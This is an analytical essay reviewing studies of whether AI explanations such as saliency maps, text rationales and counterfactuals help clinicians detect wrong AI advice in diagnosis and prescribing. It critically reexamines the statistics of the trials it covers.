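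The explanation may not have caused the fall from 65% to 48%. The two patients had different problems, and Christine's may have been easier to spot. Everyone also saw Daniel first, so practice or growing suspicion of the tool could account for the difference. The fall amounts to only four people, and even if nobody else treated the two patients differently, a split of four to none would happen by chance one time in eight. There was also no unaided group, so we don't know how many participants would have sent Daniel home without the software.

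Another reason to doubt that the bar chart helped with Christine is that even a faithful chart has no bar for a problem the model never considered. A clinician has to notice that something is missing, which is harder than noticing something odd on the screen.

Wysocki and colleagues also timed each decision. The table shows the median number of seconds.

| | Participant followed the advice | Participant went against it |
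|---|---|---|
| Score only (first five patients) | 48 | 61 |
| Score and explanation (last five patients) | 38 | 84 |

With explanations, participants took more than twice as long to disagree with the tool as to agree with it. Wysocki and colleagues suspect that explanations reassured people who already agreed, and think they led people who disagreed to reflect for longer, which might reduce automation bias. The evidence for reassurance is somewhat stronger, because the fall in time to agree, from 48 to 38 seconds, was statistically significant and the rise in time to disagree, from 61 to 84 seconds, was not. But participants may simply have got faster with practice. Some of the disagreements also rejected correct advice, so the extra time did not always lead to a better answer.

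Some participants may not have read the explanations carefully. They filled in the questionnaire online and unsupervised, and nine of the 23 finished in under 15 minutes, although the researchers expected it to take about 30. In another study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from scans, and explanations made no clear difference to their speed. They averaged 17.2 seconds per image with the AI's prediction alone and 19.6 with an explanation as well.

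### How far an explanation moves a decision

Many treatments have no agreed right answer, so researchers can measure only how far the advice changes doctors' decisions. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The doctors saw the patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: what other doctors had prescribed for similar patients, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's dose with an explanation.

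The AI's suggestion clearly influenced doctors' doses, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. Compared with the doses that doctors chose for the same patients from the data alone, fluid doses differed by an average of 90 ml an hour when doctors saw the suggestion, and by 85 ml an hour when they also saw the explanation. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount in both cases.

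The explanation was rather thin. The AI had sorted past patients into 750 groups, and the screen listed the five measurements on which the new patient was most typical of the assigned group. This helps explain why the AI chose the group, but not why patients in that group should receive a particular dose. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

An unchanged average could in principle conceal better judgement, but this experiment could not detect it, because nobody knew which doses were right.

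Afterwards the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Trainees gave them an average of 2.22 and consultants 1.97. The ratings did not predict how closely a doctor had followed the explained suggestions, so Nagendran and colleagues doubt that self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations. They are probably right, but this comparison is not the best evidence. A doctor may find an explanation useful because it shows that the suggested dose is foolish, and would then rate the explanation highly but ignore the suggestion.

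In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) found that explanations made an AI's advice more influential, although the people they influenced reported no more trust in the system. They recruited healthcare workers online and analysed answers from 28, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant estimated two patients' chances of having a heart attack soon, before and after seeing the AI's prediction. For one patient, the prediction came with an explanation that highlighted the past illnesses that had counted most, showed which missing ones would have changed the prediction, and summarised both in a few sentences.

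The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation, so at least half of the participants did not change their estimates. With the explanation it was 0.31. The AI always predicted a heart attack, which the researchers counted as 100%, so someone who first estimated 40% and gave the advice this much weight would have finished at about 59%.

Yet participants' stated trust in the system and the change in their confidence were almost the same with and without the explanation. Many disliked the explanation that had influenced them. One young doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found that the decision became "a lengthy and arduous process".

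All the advice in this experiment was right, so the result shows only that the explanation persuaded the participants, who were mostly nurses.

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023) also used weight of advice, in a study of physicians making rapid triage decisions, and found no difference between advice with and without an explanation. In a questionnaire afterwards, some physicians questioned particular items in the explanations, and the researchers suspect that these doubts led them to dismiss the advice. If so, those physicians did become more critical, but this result doesn't show that they became better at judging the advice. Physicians who said they trusted computer models more also gave the advice more weight, so self-report and behaviour agreed on that point.

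### Where doctors look

Doctors can use an explanation to catch an error only if they look at it when the advice seems wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive care doctors looked. Each doctor examined six simulated cases of sepsis on a mannequin and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses surrounded by four different explanations, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerously high or low.

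The doctors noticed the unsafe advice. They made an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the AI screen in the unsafe cases and 704 in the safe ones. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in the unsafe cases and 75 in the safe ones, a difference that may be due to chance. Doctors also rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but the researchers found no sign that the explanations helped them do so.

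Explanations could still help doctors reject bad advice, despite these findings. The study had no comparison group without explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a modest difference in attention. More importantly, they showed the same explanations for a given patient whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so even a doctor who studied them closely would have found little to separate good advice from bad. The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme, so many doctors probably needed no help in rejecting them.

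The doctors rated the explanations highly this time, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings did not correlate with how often they had looked at any of the four explanations. With so few doctors, the study could easily have missed a weak correlation, and a doctor may grasp a simple chart at a glance and rightly call it useful. Still, a high rating is not reliable evidence that a doctor studied the explanation.

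### What clinicians can and can't report

Clinicians are the best source on whether they can read a display and what they want it to show. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three explanations of the same prediction. Most preferred the SHAP chart because they found its graphics intuitive. But staff in several of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed could not follow SHAP charts, so a designer would do well to ask the system's intended users.

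Clinicians can also give reasons for their behaviour that researchers would otherwise have to guess. For example, some intensive care doctors thought the features the AI listed were physiologically implausible, which researchers could not have learned from dose measurements alone.

Clinicians' predictions about themselves are less dependable. The Norwegian clinicians could not say what explanation they needed until they had used the system. In the study of pregnancy scans, participants rated their agreement that they would be comfortable using machine learning for this task in their own practice. The average fell from 4.30 out of 5 before they tried it to 3.50 afterwards. The attitudes clinicians express in an interview about a prototype may therefore change after they use it on a few cases.

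Self-reports are limited mainly because clinicians usually don't know which advice was wrong. In the study by Wysocki and colleagues, 15 of the 23 professionals made the unsafe decision to send Daniel home. When the questionnaire then asked whether the tool helped them make safe decisions, they could answer sincerely without realising their mistake. Similarly, a clinician who says that explanations make her more critical may be right that she now pauses more often or feels less sure of the advice. Larger experiments that include wrong advice are needed to test whether she also judges the advice better.

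Clinicians can even rate the worse explanation higher. Baskerville and colleagues showed radiologists some explanations that exposed faulty logic in the simulated AI, such as a crude reliance on distance from the main tumour. The radiologists often mistook this for a fault in the explanation and rated it lower. They might well have given a higher rating to a smoother explanation that hid the faulty logic.

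## Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice?

Three experiments with a total of 712 clinicians tested whether explanations help them reject wrong advice. Each compared clinicians' decisions without advice, with advice alone, and with the same kind of advice plus an explanation. Some of the advice was wrong. Prescribers chose antidepressants in one experiment, hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in another, and neurosurgeons graded brain tumours in the third. In all three, wrong advice led clinicians to make mistakes, and explanations did not reliably prevent them. The results were more encouraging in a study of brain scans, but mainly when the advice was right.

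### Choosing an antidepressant

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) studied 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each worked through 17 online scenarios about five invented patients, whose names and ages changed each time they reappeared. In five scenarios, clinicians chose a drug without help. In the other 12, they saw a recommendation supposedly from a machine learning model, and four of these were wrong.

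The researchers in fact chose the recommendations themselves, without a model, using ratings from five specialists in psychiatric drugs. The specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). The researchers recommended a top-rated drug as right advice and a bottom-rated drug as wrong advice. For a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for instance, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which is a less preferred option for such patients under treatment guidelines. Four reasonable alternatives appeared below it, so a clinician who doubted the top recommendation could find a better drug on the same screen.

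Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a "placebo" sentence that said only that the advice used the patient's diagnostic codes, a feature-based explanation that listed four items from the patient's history that had supposedly driven the prediction, or prescribing rules that applied to the patient. The table shows the average score of the drugs clinicians chose. Without any advice, the average score was 0.357.

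| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo sentence | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Jacobs and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, only the clinicians who saw a feature-based explanation scored significantly below the unaided baseline (0.262 against 0.357). They concluded that explanations can make over-reliance worse.

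The gap of 0.095 from the baseline does not by itself show that the explanation did harm, because clinicians in the baseline scenarios had neither a recommendation nor an explanation. The explanation's effect is the difference between wrong advice with an explanation (0.262) and without one (0.298). On these figures, the wrong advice alone accounts for 0.059 of the fall and the explanation for the remaining 0.036.

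A gap of 0.036 could easily be due to chance, since each of the two averages has a margin of error of about ±0.048. The fall was significant with the explanation and not without it, but that doesn't show the explanation mattered, because two results can land on either side of the significance threshold without differing significantly from each other.

The experiment provides little evidence that a list of features helps clinicians spot bad advice. A rough calculation from the margins of error puts the effect of the list between a loss of 0.10 and a gain of 0.03, so any benefit was small. But the test was hard for this kind of explanation, because no model had produced the advice. The four listed items described no actual reasoning in which a clinician could have found a flaw.

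The scores measure the quality of the drug clinicians chose, which is not quite the same as whether they followed the advice. Someone who rejected venlafaxine and picked another poor drug would also have scored zero. Unaided clinicians agreed with the specialists so rarely that they would have scored higher by choosing a fair drug every time. Following every recommendation would have scored higher still, at 0.667, but clinicians with the AI averaged 0.356, almost exactly their unaided score. They seem to have ignored most of the advice. Even among clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning, only 34% of choices matched the recommendation.

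Clinicians were also about as confident with wrong advice (averaging 3.62 out of 5) as with no advice (3.67). They rated wrong recommendations slightly less useful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52), a faint sign that they had noticed something, but the kind of explanation did not affect these ratings.

### Heat maps that pointed away from the lungs

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a larger experiment that better isolates the effect of explanations. They randomly assigned 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions either alone or with saliency maps. US regulators had encouraged developers to let clinicians review a model's logic. The team wanted to know whether this would help clinicians notice a faulty model.

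Participants reviewed descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was a cause. They saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard, reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from a deliberately biased one.

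The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three versions of the bias. One model always reported that heart failure was highly likely if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more. A second did the same for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and a third for COPD if the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the predictions for the other two diagnoses were standard.

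The researchers meant the heat maps to reveal the bias. For the pneumonia version, they trained a model to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The model's heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, which is about as clear a clue to what the model was doing as such a map can give. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

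Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate, and most of that loss remained when the advice came with explanations. Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows their accuracy with each kind of advice and the change from baseline in percentage points, as reported in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
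| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

Clinicians who saw biased predictions lost 9.1 points with heat maps and 11.3 points without them, so the 9.1-point loss alone is not evidence that the explanations did harm. Those who saw the maps did slightly better, by 2.3 points before rounding, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have done slight harm or may have prevented more than half of the loss. Jabbour's summary was that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on over-reliance. That is a reasonable reading of the average, but the interval is too wide to rule out an effect.

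Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that the standard model improved accuracy and that adding explanations improved it further. We should be cautious about this result too, because the extra gain was 1.5 points and the confidence intervals for the two improvements (0.5 to 5.2 and 2.0 to 6.9) overlap heavily. Accuracy was slightly higher with heat maps for both the standard and the biased model, as we would expect if explanations improved judgement, and a much larger experiment might confirm a small benefit. But clinicians who saw the biased model's heat maps were still nine points less accurate than clinicians with no AI.

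Comparing standard and biased models only approximates comparing right and wrong advice, because a standard model makes some mistakes and a model that reports pneumonia in everyone over 80 can be right about an individual patient. Most of the lost accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a condition that the patient didn't have. We would expect this if they were following the biased models, which tended to report disease too readily.

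In the study, 66.7% of participants did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so they had little reason to search the maps for signs of it. The researchers suggested that this may be one reason the explanations failed, and that clinicians might also need training and experience in reading such maps. A warning about bias might have made participants study the maps more carefully, but it might equally have made them warier of every prediction, including the good ones.

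The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and answered a web survey instead of treating patients. Specialists who read X-rays all day might have found a highlighted collarbone more informative.

### Three tumours that the AI misread

Researchers planted the errors in both of those experiments. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues used a real model's mistakes in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in residency training, to grade gliomas (a type of brain tumour) from MRI scans. The neurosurgeons had to decide whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the highest grade, or a grade II or III glioma.

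Each participant read scans from up to 25 patients. They first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their answer. They then saw a saliency map, which used colour to show the regions that had influenced the AI, and could revise their answer again. The AI was right about 22 of the patients and wrong about three. The researchers compared 16 methods of generating the maps and chose the most faithful, which addressed the common objection that saliency maps don't accurately show what influenced the AI.

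Doctors' average accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, a significant improvement. It reached 88.5% with the colour map, but that further rise could well be chance (p = 0.35). Doctors using the AI were not significantly more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 88.0%.

Jin and colleagues also published counts of individual decisions, from which right and wrong advice can be separated.

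| Correct decisions by doctors | Unaided | After the prediction | After the colour map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right (670 decisions) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| AI was wrong (89 decisions) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

The predictions led doctors to correct 36 of their mistakes and abandon eight correct answers. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct decisions fell from 56% to 47% after doctors saw its prediction, and was 48% after they saw the colour map.

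Doctors were agreeing with a wrong prediction in 47 decisions when they saw the map. In three of these, they changed their minds and caught the error. In two other decisions, doctors who had rejected wrong advice then accepted it. Across all cases, doctors made 13 changes after seeing the map, nine for the better and four for the worse. This is weak evidence that the map helped, because a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely.

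Most of the shared errors had little to do with automation bias, because in 39 of the 47 decisions the doctor had given the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's. To correct these errors, the map would have had to make doctors doubt a reading that the AI had just confirmed. Before each map appeared, the researchers asked whether the doctor wanted to see it, and doctors were more likely to say yes when they disagreed with the AI. About two-thirds of participants wanted an explanation for fewer than 30% of scans.

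According to Jin and colleagues, the maps failed because they showed locations without explaining what was there or why it pointed to one tumour grade over another. A map might highlight only part of a tumour's edge, or areas outside the tumour. One neurosurgeon thought a highlighted region might be dead tissue in the tumour's centre, but then noticed more of it elsewhere that the map had not highlighted, and found this "just confusing".

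This account is plausible, but it rests on interviews with five participants and written comments, and the experiment did not include a fuller explanation for comparison. The researchers' four sample maps also show that a doctor who trusted predictions with convincing maps and dismissed those with odd ones would sometimes be wrong. Doctors rated how well each map matched their own clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The maps for two correct predictions averaged 7.3 and 3.1, and those for two wrong predictions averaged 4.1 and 6.7. Jin and colleagues picked these examples to show the contrast, so we can't tell from them how common it was.

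The experiment could have missed a real benefit. All 89 decisions about wrong advice concerned just three patients, and the researchers question the reference diagnosis for one of the tumours that the AI supposedly misread. Doctors also saw the colour map last, after committing to an answer twice, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have been reluctant to change it again. The same reluctance may have affected the radiologists who changed only one lung cancer staging after seeing about 30 explanations, since they had also already committed to their answers.

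### Better use of right advice

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reported a much more positive result from a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier account of the research. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, including other physicians and trainees.

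Each participant looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 patients' CT scans. They read every case three times in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was wrong in 20% of cases.

With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A reader who diagnosed 80% of scans correctly without AI would get about 88% right with this advice. That is a worthwhile gain, but much of it may have come from the advice rather than the explanation, because readers received both. The baseline comparison in the antidepressant study has the same problem, in the opposite direction. The 1.84 figure also leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong.

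Other findings favour the annotations. Gaube and colleagues report that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, especially in harder cases where there was a bleed. Readers also rated annotated advice as slightly more useful than a bare prediction. An annotation might help here because a reader who doubts the AI can look at the marked spot and perhaps see a small bleed that she had missed.

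However, Gaube and colleagues do not claim that the annotations correspondingly reduced over-reliance, so readers may have become more willing to accept any advice. The researchers also call for measures beyond current explanation methods.

Their main finding is that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. This may be partly because most of the recommendations were right. With 40 right recommendations and ten wrong ones, rejecting a tenth of the right advice causes four errors, while following three-tenths of the wrong advice causes three. But this mix is closer to real use than an even split, and other researchers have seen the same reluctance to accept good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, in which rejecting good advice was more common and more harmful than accepting bad advice. Where that is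 true, an explanation can improve average accuracy just by making the AI more persuasive, as it did for the credulous doctors in the earlier worked example.

An earlier chest X-ray study is consistent with this. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which included 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists. The non-radiologists diagnosed more accurately when the X-rays were annotated, but the radiologists showed no clear benefit. The X-ray study's title attributes the gain to "correct explainable AI advice".

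### Mixed results across the field

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Five of these found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse.

The review also describes two studies in which clinicians accepted more correct advice when it came with an explanation, and performed better as a result. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI or their sense of understanding it, a sensible reaction that might lead them to reject the advice. But in three studies, according to Jackson and colleagues, explanations made clinicians more likely to do badly when the AI was wrong. One of the three appears to be the antidepressant experiment, where the evidence for this depends on the comparison with unaided clinicians. The case that explanations increase over-reliance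 is therefore somewhat weaker than one would expect from three studies.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, paint a brighter picture. They reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or with ways of communicating uncertainty. Thirty-eight of the 53 reported better interpretability and diagnostic accuracy, while 22 reported that the format mattered, with some styles adding mental effort or encouraging over-reliance. (The numbers add up to more than 53 because some studies reported both.)

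The gap between 38 out of 53 and five out of 13 probably reflects what the reviewers counted more than how well explanations work. Strong and colleagues included confidence scores, which are not explanations. They also set no minimum number of decision-makers, whereas Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 per study, and the advantages they counted did not have to involve wrong advice. Neither count measures how often explanations help clinicians catch errors.

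Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at trust instead of accuracy. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in five of the ten studies they found, made no difference in three and had varied effects in two. Only one of the ten comes close to testing whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice. In that study of chemotherapy prescribing, 41 physicians and pharmacists were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

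Most of the studies are small. Gambetti and colleagues surveyed 31 evaluations and report that they typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies, and the nine that report their sample size had between two and 295 participants, with a median of 31. Jackson and colleagues excluded 222 papers after reading them in full because they had too few participants.

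Small samples are a particular problem here because wrong advice makes up only part of each test. Suppose 20 clinicians each see four wrong recommendations, two with explanations and two without. That gives 40 decisions in each condition. If clinicians reject about half of the wrong advice, the margin of error on the difference between conditions is roughly 22 percentage points, even if we treat every decision as independent. An explanation that helped clinicians catch 60% of errors instead of 50% would usually go undetected. Many studies that found no effect may therefore have been too small to detect one.

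Besides their small size, another weakness of these studies is their risk of bias. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The neurosurgeons' experiment was one of the eight, even though the AI was wrong about only three of its patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk as moderate or higher in all ten studies they reviewed.

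Combining many small experiments could in principle give a more precise answer, but their tasks, designs and outcome measures vary too widely for a simple average. For this reason, Strong and colleagues warn against treating their totals as pooled estimates. A useful pooled estimate would also need separate figures for right and wrong advice, which most of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed did not report.

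## Does the kind of explanation matter?

These studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of explanation. A colour map over a brain tumour, a list of four items from a patient's history and a mark on a suspected bleed give a clinician very different things to check. In the best comparisons, researchers attached different explanations to the same advice, some of which was wrong. The results suggest that the kind of explanation matters, but often because some kinds are more persuasive than others.

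### Saliency maps, text or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared saliency maps, written rationales and the two together. The 85 participants ranged from medical students to radiology trainees. All had learned to read chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with the AI's advice alone and 20 with each of the three kinds of explanation. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

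A real model produced both the advice and the explanations. The researchers had trained it on findings and reasons from radiologists' reports, so its rationales read like a radiologist's. The researchers made the saliency maps with Grad-CAM. Participants thought they were using four different AI systems, but the same image classifier made all the predictions.

Across all the X-rays, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with saliency maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two combined. They also agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw only text, compared with an average of 63.8% with the other displays.

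Agreeing more readily helps when the advice is right. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants did 6.6 points better with text than with saliency maps. Text seems to have made them more willing to accept advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

Kayser and colleagues conclude that text explanations lead to over-reliance, but their evidence is a little weaker than that suggests, because the differences of 6.2 and 7.3 points are between text and other explanations. When the advice was wrong, they report a significant difference between text and no explanation only for cases where the text was mostly correct. Some of the study's results also lost their significance once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

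On average, participants ranked the system with text explanations first, the one with both text and saliency maps second, the one with no explanation third and the one with only saliency maps last. They guessed that the system with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose its display by asking these doctors would probably have picked text, which did worst when the AI was wrong.

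### Correct reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Three experienced radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. An explanation can be correct in this sense without being faithful, since it may accurately describe a shadow on the lung that played no part in the model's prediction. It can also be correct when the advice is wrong. For example, the AI might correctly point to a hazy patch in the lower right lung but report pneumonia when the cause is fluid from heart failure.

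Kayser and colleagues gave names to the four possible combinations.

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation less correct |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Convincing | Confusing |
| **AI is wrong** | Misleading | Revealing |

The "misleading" case separates checking whether the stated reasons are true from asking whether they justify the diagnosis. The first check is enough to alert a doctor when the reasons are false, but it will reassure a doctor who stops there when the reasons are true and the diagnosis is wrong. For example, the woman with the unwitnessed seizure did have high lactate, but she did not have sepsis.

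When wrong advice came with a mostly correct text explanation, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when it came with none. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, and its highly rated explanations led participants to agree.

Saliency maps also lowered accuracy, by 4.9 points, when their quality did not match the advice (the "misleading" and "confusing" cases). When quality and advice matched (the "convincing" and "revealing" cases), text and map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, although the gain is given as 4.3 elsewhere in the paper. This benefit was still significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

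Participants appear to have used the quality of the explanation as a clue to the quality of the advice, at least when they could see a map. This is a form of better judgement, but it is only as reliable as the clue. In this experiment, wrong advice generally came with less correct explanations. The researchers chose X-rays so that good and bad explanations appeared about equally often, so mismatches between the quality of the explanation and the quality of the advice may be rarer in practice than in the test. But a better model might describe an X-ray accurately even when its diagnosis was wrong, and poor explanations would then be a less useful warning.

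Faults may also be easier to notice in saliency maps than in text. When participants correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated saliency maps as more useful the less correct the maps were, but showed no such pattern with text. A patch of colour in the wrong place can itself be a reason to doubt the advice, whereas a doctor has to compare a faulty sentence with the image to notice the fault.

### Reasons from a language model

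The text in that experiment came from a model built for chest X-rays. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested a general language model, GPT-4, with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 real cases, estimated the probabilities of the possible diagnoses, saw GPT-4's advice and revised the estimates, earning more money for better ones. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw the reasons for it. GPT-4 was right 73.4% of the time.

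Adding reasons raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Together, these figures imply a net gain of about 1.9 points, although Khanna and colleagues report 3.2. The advice was right in 73.4% of cases, so the improvement there adds about 3.2 points to overall accuracy, and the decline in the other 26.6% subtracts about 1.2.

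At these rates, adding reasons improves average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, and almost any system good enough to use would be. But more of the AI's errors would be missed, and the better average would hide this, as with the credulous doctors in the earlier worked example.

Khanna and colleagues also used how far students moved their estimates to calculate how accurate they must have thought the AI was. When the advice came with reasons, students responded as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong, both above its true accuracy of 73.4%. The researchers describe this as a uniform inflation of trust, but the nine-point gap suggests that students found wrong advice somewhat less convincing. Crediting the reasons with this would require showing that the gap was smaller without them.

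The students who had been least sure of the diagnosis were the most affected. They gained 13.8 points from right advice with reasons and lost 14.4 from wrong advice. Students also underestimated by 23% how persuasive explained advice would be. Showing the advice as probabilities instead of a single diagnosis reduced its influence, but students still gave explained advice too much weight.

Medical students have less knowledge than practising physicians to check a rationale against, so these figures may overstate the effect in hospitals. But Digital Health Insights reports another experiment with the same pattern, in which wrong AI answers lowered accuracy by 21.1% when a language model explained them and by 14.6% when it did not.

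All these rationales supported the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead showed users reasons against the answer when they reported high trust in the AI. Over-reliance fell, and the total of over-reliance and under-reliance also fell in almost all the settings. Text can evidently make people more sceptical or more accepting, depending on whether it argues against the answer or for it.

### A box on the image or a typical case

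In 2022, a team led by Johns Hopkins University asked 220 US physicians to each read eight chest X-rays with the help of a simulated AI. For some physicians, a box on the X-ray marked the region behind the AI's advice. The others saw the X-ray next to a typical example of the diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. The researchers randomly chose which X-rays came with wrong advice, so it did not always fall on the hardest cases.

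| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the image | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly did better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was 2.5 points, with a rough margin of error of eight points either way. That difference could easily be due to chance, and boxes may have increased over-reliance a good deal or slightly reduced it.

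An accuracy of about 25% with wrong advice is alarming, but not all of the errors were over-reliance. A physician could reject the AI's diagnosis and still not find the right one. One X-ray showed a broken rib, and even when the AI correctly said so, only 64% of physicians shown a box and 46% of those shown a typical example gave the right answer. No group worked without AI, so we don't know how many physicians would have missed the fracture unaided. No group saw the advice without an explanation either, so we don't know whether boxes, which beat typical examples, also beat a bare prediction.

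When the advice was right, more than half of the boxes' advantage came from two of the eight X-rays, the broken rib and a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. This suggests that boxes help by showing a doctor where to find something she has overlooked, so that she can look for herself. A picture of another patient's hernia is less help in finding the one on the X-ray she is reading.

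The researchers favoured a more worrying interpretation, based on how quickly physicians came to agree with the AI. They called this measure "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. Physicians agreed faster when shown boxes than when shown typical examples, whether the advice was right or wrong. That is a reason for concern, but speed alone doesn't show that they skipped the check, because looking inside a box takes less time than comparing two X-rays.

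Physicians' ratings again did not match their performance. They rated the advice about equally useful with either kind of explanation, although one kind led to noticeably better diagnoses when the AI was right.

### What would change the output

Counterfactual explanations might be the best kind for prompting critical thought, because they show the user how the AI could have reached a different answer. Lee and Chew tested this idea with seven therapists and ten laypeople in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and rated how complete the movement was and whether the person leaned or twisted to manage it. They then saw an AI's rating and could change their own.

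In one condition, the AI's rating came with a chart of the three measurements that had influenced it most, according to SHAP. The other condition added a written counterfactual to the same kind of chart, for example that the rating would drop from full to limited movement if two joint measurements were lower. Each participant judged eight cases per condition, and the AI was wrong about five of them, all genuine model errors rather than staged ones.

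The table shows how many more outputs participants rejected when they also had counterfactuals.

| | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 11 more (of 35) | 28 more (of 50) |
| Right outputs rejected | 6 more (of 21) | 4 more (of 30) |

Counterfactuals reduced over-reliance, as Lee and Chew conclude, but they also led therapists to reject more correct outputs. The rejection rate rose by 31 percentage points for wrong outputs and 29 points for right ones, which is almost exactly what would happen if therapists had become more sceptical of the AI in general. They made more correct decisions overall only because most of the AI's outputs were wrong. If the AI had been right 80 times in 100, the same increases would have led therapists to reject about six more wrong outputs and about 23 more right ones.

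The laypeople did seem to become better judges, since they rejected far more of the wrong outputs but only a few more of the right ones. Ten laypeople and seven therapists are too few to make either result secure.

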